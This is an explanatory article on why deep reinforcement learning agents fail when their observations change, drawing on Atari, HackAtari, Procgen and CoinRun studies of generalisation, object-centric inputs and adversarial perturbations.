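# Why deep reinforcement learning agents fail when their observations change

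## How a deep RL agent learns, and how its inputs can change

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) adds a neural network, which lets the agent work from raw inputs such as video frames. By 2015, deep RL agents had learned to play many Atari 2600 games at a human level, directly from the screen. They needed a great deal of experience, and the skills such agents learn are often brittle. An agent that performs well can fail when an object changes colour, a sensor reading goes missing, or two things that used to move together stop doing so.

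Pong, Atari's table-tennis game, is simple enough to illustrate most of the ideas involved. The agent moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen, and a computer opponent does the same on the other. A player scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins.

### The learning loop

At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, its full situation. In an Atari game, the state is the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The agent receives an observation $o$, which in Pong is a picture of the screen. Each component of the observation is one input, such as a pixel in Pong or a joint angle or speed reading on a robot. The policy $\pi$, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, picks an action $a$ (in Pong, up, down or stay). The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a reward $r$. In Pong the reward is +1 when the opponent misses,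 −1 when the agent misses, and 0 on the many steps in between.

A good move may pay off only much later, so the agent tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count, and a Pong agent would have no reason to start moving towards the ball early.

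A value function gives the return that an agent can expect. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The deep Q-network (DQN), the design behind the early Atari results, learns an estimate of $Q$ and plays whichever action has the highest estimate. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, set out its training rule. For each recorded step the algorithm compares the current estimate with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and it adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference:

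$$L = \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

Over many repetitions, the value of winning a point spreads backwards from the moment the opponent misses to the paddle positions that led to it. Other deep RL methods adjust the policy directly, or train a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic).

Ordinary supervised learning uses a fixed dataset, such as a collection of labelled pictures for an image classifier, but a deep RL agent trains on data that its own actions produce, so the data change as its policy changes. DQN stores its recent experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. Hausknecht and Stone point out that the contents of this memory keep changing, so weights that had seemed to settle may have to change again. In Pong, a beginner that misses every serve fills its memory with short, lost rallies and collects almost no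 data about long ones. A strong player collects little data about the awkward positions that its own play avoids. If the game always draws the ball white, neither player will ever collect a frame in which it is purple.

### Full and partial observability

An environment is fully observable if the observation is equivalent to the state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) expresses this as $O(s) = s$, where the observation function $O$ maps states to observations. Under partial observability, $O$ loses information, and two different states can produce the same observation. If the mapping is also noisy, it becomes a probability distribution, $p(o \mid s)$.

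A single frame of Pong is partially observable because it shows the ball's position but not its direction, which the agent needs to choose the right move. The usual remedy is to give the network the last four frames at once, which together show the ball's velocity. Hausknecht and Stone examined the 49 Atari games in the original DQN study and could not identify one that remained partially observable given four frames.

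Partial observability is part of the task throughout training, and an agent with memory can learn to work around it. It differs from a missing input, which is available during training but absent at test time.

### Measuring experience and generalisation

Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. It has no standard formula. One can count the environment steps an agent takes to reach a chosen score, but benchmarks more often fix the number of steps and compare scores. A related quantity, cumulative regret, does have an exact definition. Murphy defines it as the expected difference between the total reward the best possible policy would have earned so far and the total the agent earned. A slow learner accumulates regret, but regret also rises when an agent takes risks while exploring, even if that exploration improves its later performance.

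An agent's training experience varies in the number of distinct environments as well as the number of steps. In a standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates from random seeds, the agent trains for 25 million steps on only 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. Training for 25 million steps on 200,000 levels would give it the same number of steps but 1,000 times as many levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the number of distinct environments an agent needs its context efficiency.

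The same survey defines the generalisation gap. A context $c$ is whatever fixes one version of the environment, such as a level seed or a colour scheme, and $\mathbf{R}(\pi, C)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ over a set of contexts $C$. Then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

Suppose a Pong agent wins by an average of 20 points on the usual screen and loses by 15 on a recoloured one, a gap of 35. An agent that presses buttons at random and loses by 20 on both screens has a gap of zero, even though it plays worse on both. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, not replace it. The gap also means little if the test environments are inherently harder or use a different scoring scale. On the traditional Atari benchmark, training and test use the same game, so the gap is zero by construction,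 and for years the standard way of reporting results could not have revealed the problem.

### Five ways an input can change

"The observation changed" covers several different events, and an agent may survive one and fail under another.

The simplest kind of change is to appearance, such as a recoloured ball or a photograph behind the court. The objects' positions and movements stay the same, and so does the best action in each situation.

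An input can also go missing or turn noisy. In Hausknecht and Stone's Flickering Pong, the whole screen goes blank at each step with probability 0.5. This removes information, so even a perfect player might do worse, and some drop in score is not evidence that the agent was badly trained.

A third kind of change alters an irrelevant input, one that the best action does not depend on. For example, moving the score digits in Pong to the bottom of the screen removes nothing that a player needs. *MaDi* (2023), which presents a method for learning to hide distracting pixels, describes irrelevant pixels as those that contribute nothing to the optimal $Q$. Relevance depends on the task, so the type of input alone does not determine it. Colour hardly matters in Pong, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) cites an argument that the colour of the ghosts is crucial in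 *Pacman*.

In the fourth case, a correlation between inputs breaks. Pong's computer opponent keeps its paddle near the height of the ball, so the two positions carry much the same information, and an agent can do well in training by following its opponent. If the opponent then stands still, its position no longer indicates where the ball is, even though the ball is still visible. Kirk and colleagues explain more generally that when two factors vary together throughout training, along a narrow enough band, the agent has no data from which to learn that they can vary separately.

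Finally, adversarial perturbations are small changes chosen to do harm. An attacker with access to the network calculates which slight changes in pixel values would push the policy hardest towards a wrong action, and adds them to the frame. The picture may look untouched to a person. Random noise of the same size might have no effect, because it isn't selected to mislead the policy.

### Where these changes sit in a taxonomy of shifts

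Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to bring order to claims that a method is "robust to distributional shift", which often rest on tests of one or two particular changes. They split a single step of interaction into factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

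Each factor can change. $p(s)$ is the distribution of starting states, $p(o \mid s)$ is the observation mechanism, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the dynamics and $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ is the reward. The remaining factor, $p(a \mid s,o)$, shifts if an engineer alters how the policy runs, for instance by rounding its numbers to save memory, but ordinary learning does not count as a shift. The taxonomy also records whether the change happens between training and deployment, during continued learning, or both.

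Applied to Pong, the scheme gives a result that may surprise.

| Change | Factor that changes |
|---|---|
| Altered appearance | Starting state, if the new colours last the whole episode; dynamics, if they shift during play |
| Missing or noisy input | Observation mechanism |
| Moved irrelevant input | Starting state, if the layout is new from the outset; observation mechanism, if the camera moved |
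| Broken correlation | Dynamics, when the opponent behaves differently |
| Perturbation chosen to do harm | Observation mechanism |

The last two rows are inferences from the definitions. The adversarial case does not fit neatly, because $p(o \mid s)$ conditions only on the state, while an attacker who uses the network's weights makes the observation depend on the policy too.

Researchers classify the first entry, a recoloured screen, in different ways. Most would call it the standard example of a changed observation, and Kirk and colleagues do class visual variation that way. Wibowo and colleagues treat colour as part of the state of the scene, so a new colour is a new starting state, which the camera records faithfully. Both usages are consistent, but they differ in how much the word "state" covers. As a result, when Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven published studies, they counted none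 as a test of the observation mechanism, even though one changed background colours between training and test. The wider usage, which counts recolouring as a changed observation, seems more helpful for explaining why agents fail, since the network receives the same pixels under either classification. In this wider sense, an observation shift is any change between training and test in how the situation that matters for the task appears in the observation.

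Still, the narrower distinctions help when judging claims of robustness. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks. A method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training, 60% under the hardest colour changes and 16% under the hardest camera changes. Another method, SGQN, succeeded about 89% of the time in training, 32% under the hardest colour changes and 51% under the hardest camera changes. PIE-G therefore did better under colour changes, and SGQN did better under camera changes. The training figures are approximate because they were read off published graphs. The hardest colour and camera changes may also not be equally hard, so these results don't establish whether camera changes are worse in general.

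The taxonomy also shows why monitoring the inputs may not reveal a shift. For example, an agent might start on the left with probability 0.7 and otherwise on the right, with an accurate camera. If it later starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored, "left" still appears in 70% of first observations, so their statistics are unchanged even though every observation is wrong.

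Many well-known tests change several factors at once. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 34 combine more than one type of variation and only 10 vary the observation alone. A new Procgen level changes the layout as well as the graphics, and the alternative game modes built into Atari cartridges also alter the rules of movement. HackAtari, the set of modified games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), includes versions that simplify the task. A drop in score on such a test is a real failure to generalise, but changes in layout, rules or task may contribute as much to it as changes in appearance.

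### What "treating every input as equally necessary" can mean

One possible explanation for these failures is that deep RL agents treat every input as equally necessary. That explanation combines three claims, which need different evidence.

Before training, most standard agents have random weights and no built-in preference for the ball over the score digits. The loss $L$ above has no term for either, so any preference has to come from the reward. By the end of training, however, the policy may have learned to ignore much of its input.

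A trained policy may depend on every input, so that changing any one of them changes the action. This has to be tested for each agent. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) tested a simulated cart that must swing up a pole and balance it. They trained an ordinary network on ten inputs, which were the five numbers that describe the cart and pole and a duplicate of each. It scored 593 on average. When they replaced the duplicates with random noise, the average fell to 137, although the original five readings were intact and sufficient for the task. The policy had come to depend on inputs it didn't need. Scores varied widely between episodes, but over 1,000 test episodes a fall of that size is not chance. Two features of the training may limit how far this result generalizes. The duplicates were always accurate during training, so nothing discouraged the policy from relying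 on them. Tang and Ha also trained the network with an evolution strategy, which searches over random variations of the weights, whereas most deep RL agents use gradient-based methods.

The third claim concerns the network's architecture. An ordinary network has a fixed slot for each input, with weights fitted to whatever that slot carried in training. A version of the cart-pole network with five inputs also scored 593, but its score fell to 38 when Tang and Ha shuffled the inputs, and it could not accept ten inputs. Their alternative applies one shared module to every input and pools the results in a way that ignores order. It scored 472 normally, 471 with shuffled inputs and 461 with five noise channels added. This flexibility lowers the normal score because the network needs the first steps of each episode to identify which input is which.

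Shuffling puts wrong values into the slots, which is harsher than leaving one empty. But an ordinary network can't represent an empty slot, so it has to be filled with some value, usually a zero, which already has a meaning. In the cart-pole task, a position reading of zero means the cart is at the centre, where it should be. If that sensor fails and the software substitutes a zero, the network computes its next action as though the cart were centred, wherever it is.

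## How badly trained agents fail when inputs change

The cart-pole network lost most of its score even though the change removed no information it needed. Agents trained by gradient-based methods on more complicated tasks suffer similar losses. One of the starkest early cases came from *Amidar*, an Atari game that resembles *Pac-Man*.

### One filled-in line in *Amidar*

The player in *Amidar* moves along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it crosses each segment. Five enemies patrol the same grid, and touching one ends the game. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built their own copy of the game so they could change one feature without altering the rest. They trained a DQN, with the standard improvements of the time, until its score levelled off after about 50 million actions. Then they started it from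 its usual position with one of the board's 88 segments already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell about tenfold.

They then tested five kinds of change: removing up to four enemies, moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, adding a line segment, filling in up to four segments, and starting the player somewhere else. The agent did worst when segments were filled in or the player's starting position changed. It mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it crossed a single segment.

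Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each kind of altered board to check whether those boards were harder. On four of the five, the new agent earned between 74% and 94% of what the original agent earned on the original board, so good scores were possible. On the fifth, which had no enemies, the new agent reached only 14%, so a low score there is hard to interpret.

Witty and colleagues then compared the DQN's value estimate $\hat v(s)$ with the true value $v_\pi(s)$. On the ordinary board, the errors $\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$ were small and spread evenly around zero. On the altered boards, the estimates were too high, and the overestimates were largest where the agent did worst. An operator who relied on these estimates to detect trouble would therefore have had little warning.

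Witty and colleagues also tested the agent from unusual positions that it could in principle have reached by itself. They handed it control in the middle of games that people or other agents had been playing, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions first. Its episodes lasted longer and its value errors were smaller than when it started from positions that normal play can never produce, such as a board with a distant segment filled in before the first move.

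More training on the same board did not help, and earlier versions of the agent generalised slightly better than the final one. Some smaller networks also did better. Starting each training game with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the reward on the altered boards.

These results all come from one unusually predictable game. The player always started in the same place, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable. A memorised route would have scored well, so the results might not hold in games with more variety.

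### Changing only the picture

The Distracting Control Suite, which Stone and colleagues released in 2021, changes only the image, whereas a filled-in segment also changes the situation in the game. The suite builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks in which an agent controls simulated bodies, such as a walker or a running cheetah, and can learn from camera images. Stone and colleagues varied the colours, the background and the camera position but kept the physics and the reward the same.

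The leading methods of the time performed poorly and got worse as the distractions grew stronger. Combining distractions reduced performance more than their separate effects would suggest. Many robustness tests change one thing at a time, but a robot that moves to another room encounters new colours, a new background and a new viewing angle all at once.

PIE-G, a newer method than those Stone and colleagues tested, was designed to generalise across visual changes. It still succeeded much less often on the Adroit robot-hand tasks when the camera or the colours changed. Some of the drop from camera changes may be unavoidable, since a badly placed camera can hide what the agent needs to see, but colour changes usually don't hide anything.

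### Making the games easier

People also do worse when a task gets harder, so a test that adds difficulty can't easily distinguish a brittle agent from a competent one facing a harder problem. Blüml and colleagues therefore built their 2025 study around changes that make a game easier. In *Freeway*, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. A player who can cross through moving traffic should still be able to cross when every car stops, but the researchers found that trained agents failed to do so.

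Atari games have no openly available source code, so the tool HackAtari changes the console's memory while the game runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the tool, explains how this works in *Freeway*. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive in line.

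Modifying *Pong* takes more work. The game stores the opponent's paddle position in two memory cells, 21 and 50, but it overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect. To create a "lazy" opponent, HackAtari compares the ball's position at successive steps to tell which way it is moving. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle where it last hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

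This technique can change only what the game stores in memory. It can remove the monkeys from *Kangaroo*, a climbing game, but can't move the ladders, as Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari*. So many of its variations remove or freeze part of a game.

The first tests, in 2024, were small. The researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that improves the policy directly in small steps. They trained agents on the original version of each game for 10 million frames, with three training runs per game, then tested them on a changed version. They trained other agents on the changed version from the start. People also practised on the original game before being tested on both versions, and the researchers averaged results from at least three players.

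| Change to the game | PPO on original | Same PPO on changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People on original | People on changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| *Donkey Kong*: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| *Freeway*: all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| *Freeway*: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
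| *Frostbite*: ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| *Pong*: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| *Space Invaders*: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

PPO's score fell in every row, while the human average rose in every row except *Boxing*. Losing an arm evidently made *Boxing* harder, so that row isn't a test of simplification.

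In *Pong*, the agent lost 28.6 points when its opponent became easier to beat. It still finished about level with the human players, but they were never good at the game. In *Frostbite*, the agent lost little, but it had not learned much to begin with. The human averages are rough. On the changed *Ms. Pac-Man*, the mean human score was 6,149, with a spread of about 5,100 points.

Of the changes in the table, the one-colour *Freeway* comes closest to changing only appearance. PPO lost about a fifth of its score, even though the cars moved as before. These agents see greyscale frames, so the new colour reached the network only as lighter or darker patches. Human players' scores rose from 21.7 to 29.3 with the same change. Since a black car is no easier to dodge than a yellow one, they probably improved through practice, which may also explain some of the human gains in other rows.

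### The 2025 study and its human players

Blüml and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, which addresses the possible objection that 10 million frames is too little training. They tested several algorithms and network designs on changed versions of 15 games, without further training, and recorded how much each score differed from the score on the original game.

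Raw scores can't be averaged across games, because a good result is about 20 in *Pong* and several thousand in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The usual solution is the human-normalised score,

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. A value of 0 matches random play and a value of 1 matches the human reference score.

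IMPALA, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Its average across the changed games was still above human level. The average alone obscures most of the losses, because an agent that plays at five times the human level can lose 60% of its score and still play at twice the human level.

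People, by contrast, maintained or improved their scores on most of the 15 games, which supports the claim that the changes generally didn't make the games harder. The comparison between people and agents is still unequal, because adults already know a great deal about roads, ladders and falling objects before they play.

The paper by Blüml and colleagues is inconsistent about some of its numbers. The appendix says that 160 people took part and that the researchers kept data from 128, but the main text gives 134 at one point. The paper also mentions 30 variations in one place and lists 32, over 17 games, in another. In January 2026, its record still showed only the original version from May 2025. A difference of six participants is unlikely to change the overall result, though it could matter for a game that few people played. The paper is a preprint presented at workshops, so it deserves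 a little more caution than a fully peer-reviewed paper.

A second set of tests avoids memory editing. For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote Atari games from scratch so that they run on graphics processors and their code can be changed directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on a wider range of changes than HackAtari offers. Scores again mostly fell and rarely rose, so the earlier failures were probably not side effects of editing the console's memory. The replication is not fully independent, because the HackAtari and JAXtari teams overlap heavily and share a university, the Technical University of Darmstadt. The *Amidar* study came from a separate group.

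The rewriting project also provided an informal example of the same fragility. A policy trained on the original version of a game doesn't transfer directly to the rewritten one, even though new agents learn the two versions in much the same way. Delfosse and colleagues attribute this to minor differences in implementation and random number generation.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

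If the problem were only in how the network processes pixels, an agent given a list of objects instead should avoid it. In *Freeway*, such a list might give each car's position and speed but not its colour, so changing the colour would not change the policy's input.

Blüml and colleagues tested this with SCoBots, agents that describe the screen as objects and the relations between them, such as the distance from paddle to ball, and choose their actions from that description. SCoBots' performance fell the least of the agents in the study, by about 20% overall. But object-based agents still failed on most changes to gameplay. A list of objects protects the policy from a new colour, but it doesn't specify what to do when the cars stop or the opponent's paddle stays still.

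How the list describes each object also makes a difference. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most object-based agents receive absolute screen coordinates. In *Asterix*, where the player collects items on several platforms, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right produces different numbers on every platform, so the agent has to learn the same response many times over. Their alternative describes each object relative to an "anchor", usually the player:

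$$\Delta \mathbf{p}^i = \mathbf{p}^i - \mathbf{p}^{\text{anchor}}$$

The same subtraction applies to velocities. If the player is at (1,0) and the cauldron is at (1,5), the difference is (0,5), and it stays (0,5) when both move to another platform. Shifting the entire scene doesn't change the policy's input, so the policy must respond in the same way.

Derstroff and colleagues trained two networks on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames. The networks were identical except that one used absolute coordinates and the other used relative ones. On the changed games in HackAtari, the absolute version lost 30% of its score and the relative version lost 4%. The relative version also played better on the original games, with a human-normalised score of 1.10 against 0.54. An agent that learned from pixels scored 0.69, more than the absolute version, so a clean list of objects was no advantage by itself.

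To measure robustness, they use the share of performance that an agent retains:

$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{var}} - r_{\min}}{r_{\text{org}} - r_{\min}}$$

Here $r_{\text{org}}$ is the return on the original game, $r_{\text{var}}$ is the return on the changed game, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible return. Subtracting the minimum avoids nonsensical percentages in games with negative scores. In the 2024 *Pong* results, the minimum is −21 and the formula gives $8.4/37 = 0.23$ for PPO, which means it retained 23% of its performance. The formula gives $8.8/7.3 = 1.2$ for the human players.

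The 4% figure is the best result so far on these tests, but the conditions were favourable. Derstroff and colleagues read the objects directly from the console's memory, so recolouring a sprite could not affect what the agent perceived. They also chose the anchor themselves, and in a separate game of tag they found that the benefit depends on using an anchor relevant to the decision. The 4% isn't directly comparable with the 20% for SCoBots because the two studies used different games and lengths of training. Still, the two networks in the 2026 experiment differed only in their coordinates, so the form of the input alone can account for a large part of the loss.

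### Changes chosen to do the most damage

Unlike the researchers above, Huang and colleagues searched for the change that would hurt an agent most (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, 2017). Such changes, called adversarial perturbations, could sharply lower the scores of trained Atari agents across several learning algorithms. Some perturbations calculated for one network also harmed another that had learned the same game separately, so an attacker might not need access to the agent under attack.

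In 2020 Zhang and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary $\nu$ leaves the true state $s$ alone but replaces what the agent observes with something from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all images that differ from the real one by at most a small amount per pixel. The worst-case value of a policy is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{worst}}(s) = \min_{\nu:\ \nu(s') \in B(s')\ \text{for all } s'} \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_k))\ \text{for } k \ge t\big]$$

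The policy acts on the false observation, while the environment still responds to the real state. In a standard Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist against the strongest adversary, so protecting the agent in one state can mean accepting a worse result in another. They also showed that agents become more robust if training penalises large changes in action across $B(s)$.

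These studies show that damaging inputs exist very close to ordinary ones, but not how often an agent would meet one by chance. Witty and colleagues contrast these inputs with the changes in their own tests, such as a filled-in line in *Amidar*, which alters the actual situation in the game and was not chosen to mislead the network. Tests like theirs are probably the better guide for a robot in a new building, but the worst case matters more for a system that someone has a reason to sabotage.

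### What a fall in score leaves open

The most dramatic results in the 2024 table are for *Donkey Kong* and *Kangaroo*, where PPO's score fell to zero while people's scores rose five- to sevenfold. But PPO also scored zero when it trained on the changed games from the start. Delfosse and colleagues explain that people could now walk safely to the end of the level, whereas the agents had never received a reward for getting there. Removing the barrels and monkeys apparently also removed the sources of reward that the agents had learned to exploit. These two failures therefore reflect how the agents explore as much as how they handle a changed observation.

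In the other rows, however, PPO did well when it trained on the changed game, reaching 18.1 against the lazy opponent in *Pong* and 29.1 on *Freeway* with the cars in line. The algorithm could learn both games, so the failure was in transferring from the original version. Witty and colleagues used the same check in *Amidar*. Such retraining takes a lot of compute, but without it, a low score may only show that the algorithm can't learn the new task.

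Even with this check, the score isn't enough to identify which part of the input caused the failure. When the cars in *Freeway* drive in line, the policy may fail because it relied on a memorised rhythm of gaps or because it misjudges the speed of particular cars, and both would produce the same drop in score. In *Pong*, researchers had to make targeted changes to the opponent to show that the agent had been following the opponent's paddle.

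More carefully chosen changes can narrow the possible explanations for an agent's failure. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a test in *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. One version recolours the bricks, and the other recolours the score display and the wall above the bricks, so that both alter a similar number of pixels. If one version did more harm than the other, the amount of change to the image would be an unlikely explanation. The experiment tests ten agents for each of four algorithms and repeats the test after every million training steps to show when an agent becomes fragile.

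Another limitation is that each HackAtari agent learned only one version of one game. If the cars in training always have the same colours and speeds, a policy that depends on them earns just as much reward as one that depends only on finding a safe gap. The failures show that training did not settle on the more general policy, but no choice of test changes can show whether the same algorithm would have found it if the cars had varied during training.

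## The first explanation: too little variety in training

The first explanation is that agents fail because their training varies too little, as when the cars in *Freeway* never change. An agent can learn that a feature of its surroundings is accidental only if that feature varies while the right action stays the same. Training raises the policy's average return over the training contexts, $\mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{\text{train}})$. If $C_{\text{train}}$ holds a single version of the game, a policy that relies on accidental features of that version can reach the maximum return. If a version with different cars is added, that policy scores lower. Each further environment rules out more of the policies that worked in the earlier ones by luck.

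Researchers can test this explanation by increasing the number of training environments while keeping the algorithm, the network and the number of training steps fixed. If the explanation is right, the generalisation gap should shrink towards zero.

### More levels of the same game

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built to measure how well agents generalize. The agent runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. A program builds each level from a numerical seed, so the number of levels is practically unlimited.

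Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight agents each had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Each agent then played unseen levels from the same generator, without further learning. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it with two networks, the three-layer one from the original DQN work and a deeper one designed for IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels completed for some of the training sets.

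| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

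Both networks had a gap of about 33 points with 100 levels and less than one point with unlimited levels. The amount of experience can't explain the smaller gap, because every agent trained for the same number of steps. The agent with 100 levels spent an average of 2.56 million steps on each, while the agent with unlimited levels spent about 128 steps on each and saw most of them only once.

The network design also mattered, but only once there was enough variety. With 100 training levels, the two designs performed equally well, but with 4,000 the deeper one scored more than 17 points higher on unseen levels. So the number of environments an agent needs depends on its network as well as the game.

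The number of training levels needed to close the gap varies a great deal between games. In a second test, agents had to find their way through random mazes while seeing only the cells around them. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap between training and new mazes was still about 12 percentage points with 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at around 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, while agents with unlimited levels averaged about 16 on both. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that agents with unlimited levels scored higher even in training because the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones.

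They also tried to improve scores on unseen levels while training on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. Penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training and covering random rectangles of the image with random colours all helped. Making the agent take some random actions, or rewarding it for keeping its choices varied, helped more. This fits what Witty and colleagues found in *Amidar*, where 50 random actions at the start of each game were the best remedy. Random actions put the agent in positions it would otherwise never reach, so they probably work partly by adding variety to the same levels.

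### Sixteen games, and one fixed sequence

The CoinRun result might have been peculiar to that game, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark they introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

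Cobbe and colleagues then removed the variety by putting the levels in a fixed order, as in Atari. The agent always began with the first level and moved on only when it completed a level. It could have reached any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games it played the first several levels competently, so it seemed to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing that applied to the levels in general.

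An Atari game is a fixed sequence of this kind. This would explain why the agents in the HackAtari tests failed even after 200 million frames of training.

### Starting positions in continuous control

Simpler tasks need much less variety. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks in which the state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. They varied the number of random seeds, each of which fixes a starting state or a goal position. About 10 seeds were enough for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. Five were enough for Thrower, in which a robot arm throws a ball into a box. But when the researchers put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one counted, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100 seeds.

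Another of their experiments shows how variety might help. They divided the possible states into three bins and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each bin by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers. In Thrower and in the cart-pole task, an agent trained on one seed learned the scrambled reward. An agent trained on 100 seeds couldn't memorise so many conflicting patterns and learned the true reward instead, as long as enough of it was left. Accidental patterns tend to cancel out during training if they differ between environments, but not if all the environments share them.

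### What the network responds to

A rising test score doesn't show which parts of an image the policy has learned to use. To find out, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined the inside of CoinRun networks. They grouped the activity in a middle layer into a few features, then traced which features raised or lowered the network's estimate of success.

In an agent trained on a great many levels, features corresponded to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. To check that the policy used them, the researchers edited the weights to suppress the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. It failed 32% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

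By contrast, when an agent was trained on 100 levels, its estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many steps were left. Its features also responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

The researchers then trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, two agents for each number, and two people rated how many of each agent's eight features were interpretable. With 100 levels, the agents completed about 63% of unseen levels and the average rating was 20%. With 10,000 levels, the figures were 97% and 68%, and with 100,000 they were 99% and 84%. The ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level agents, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

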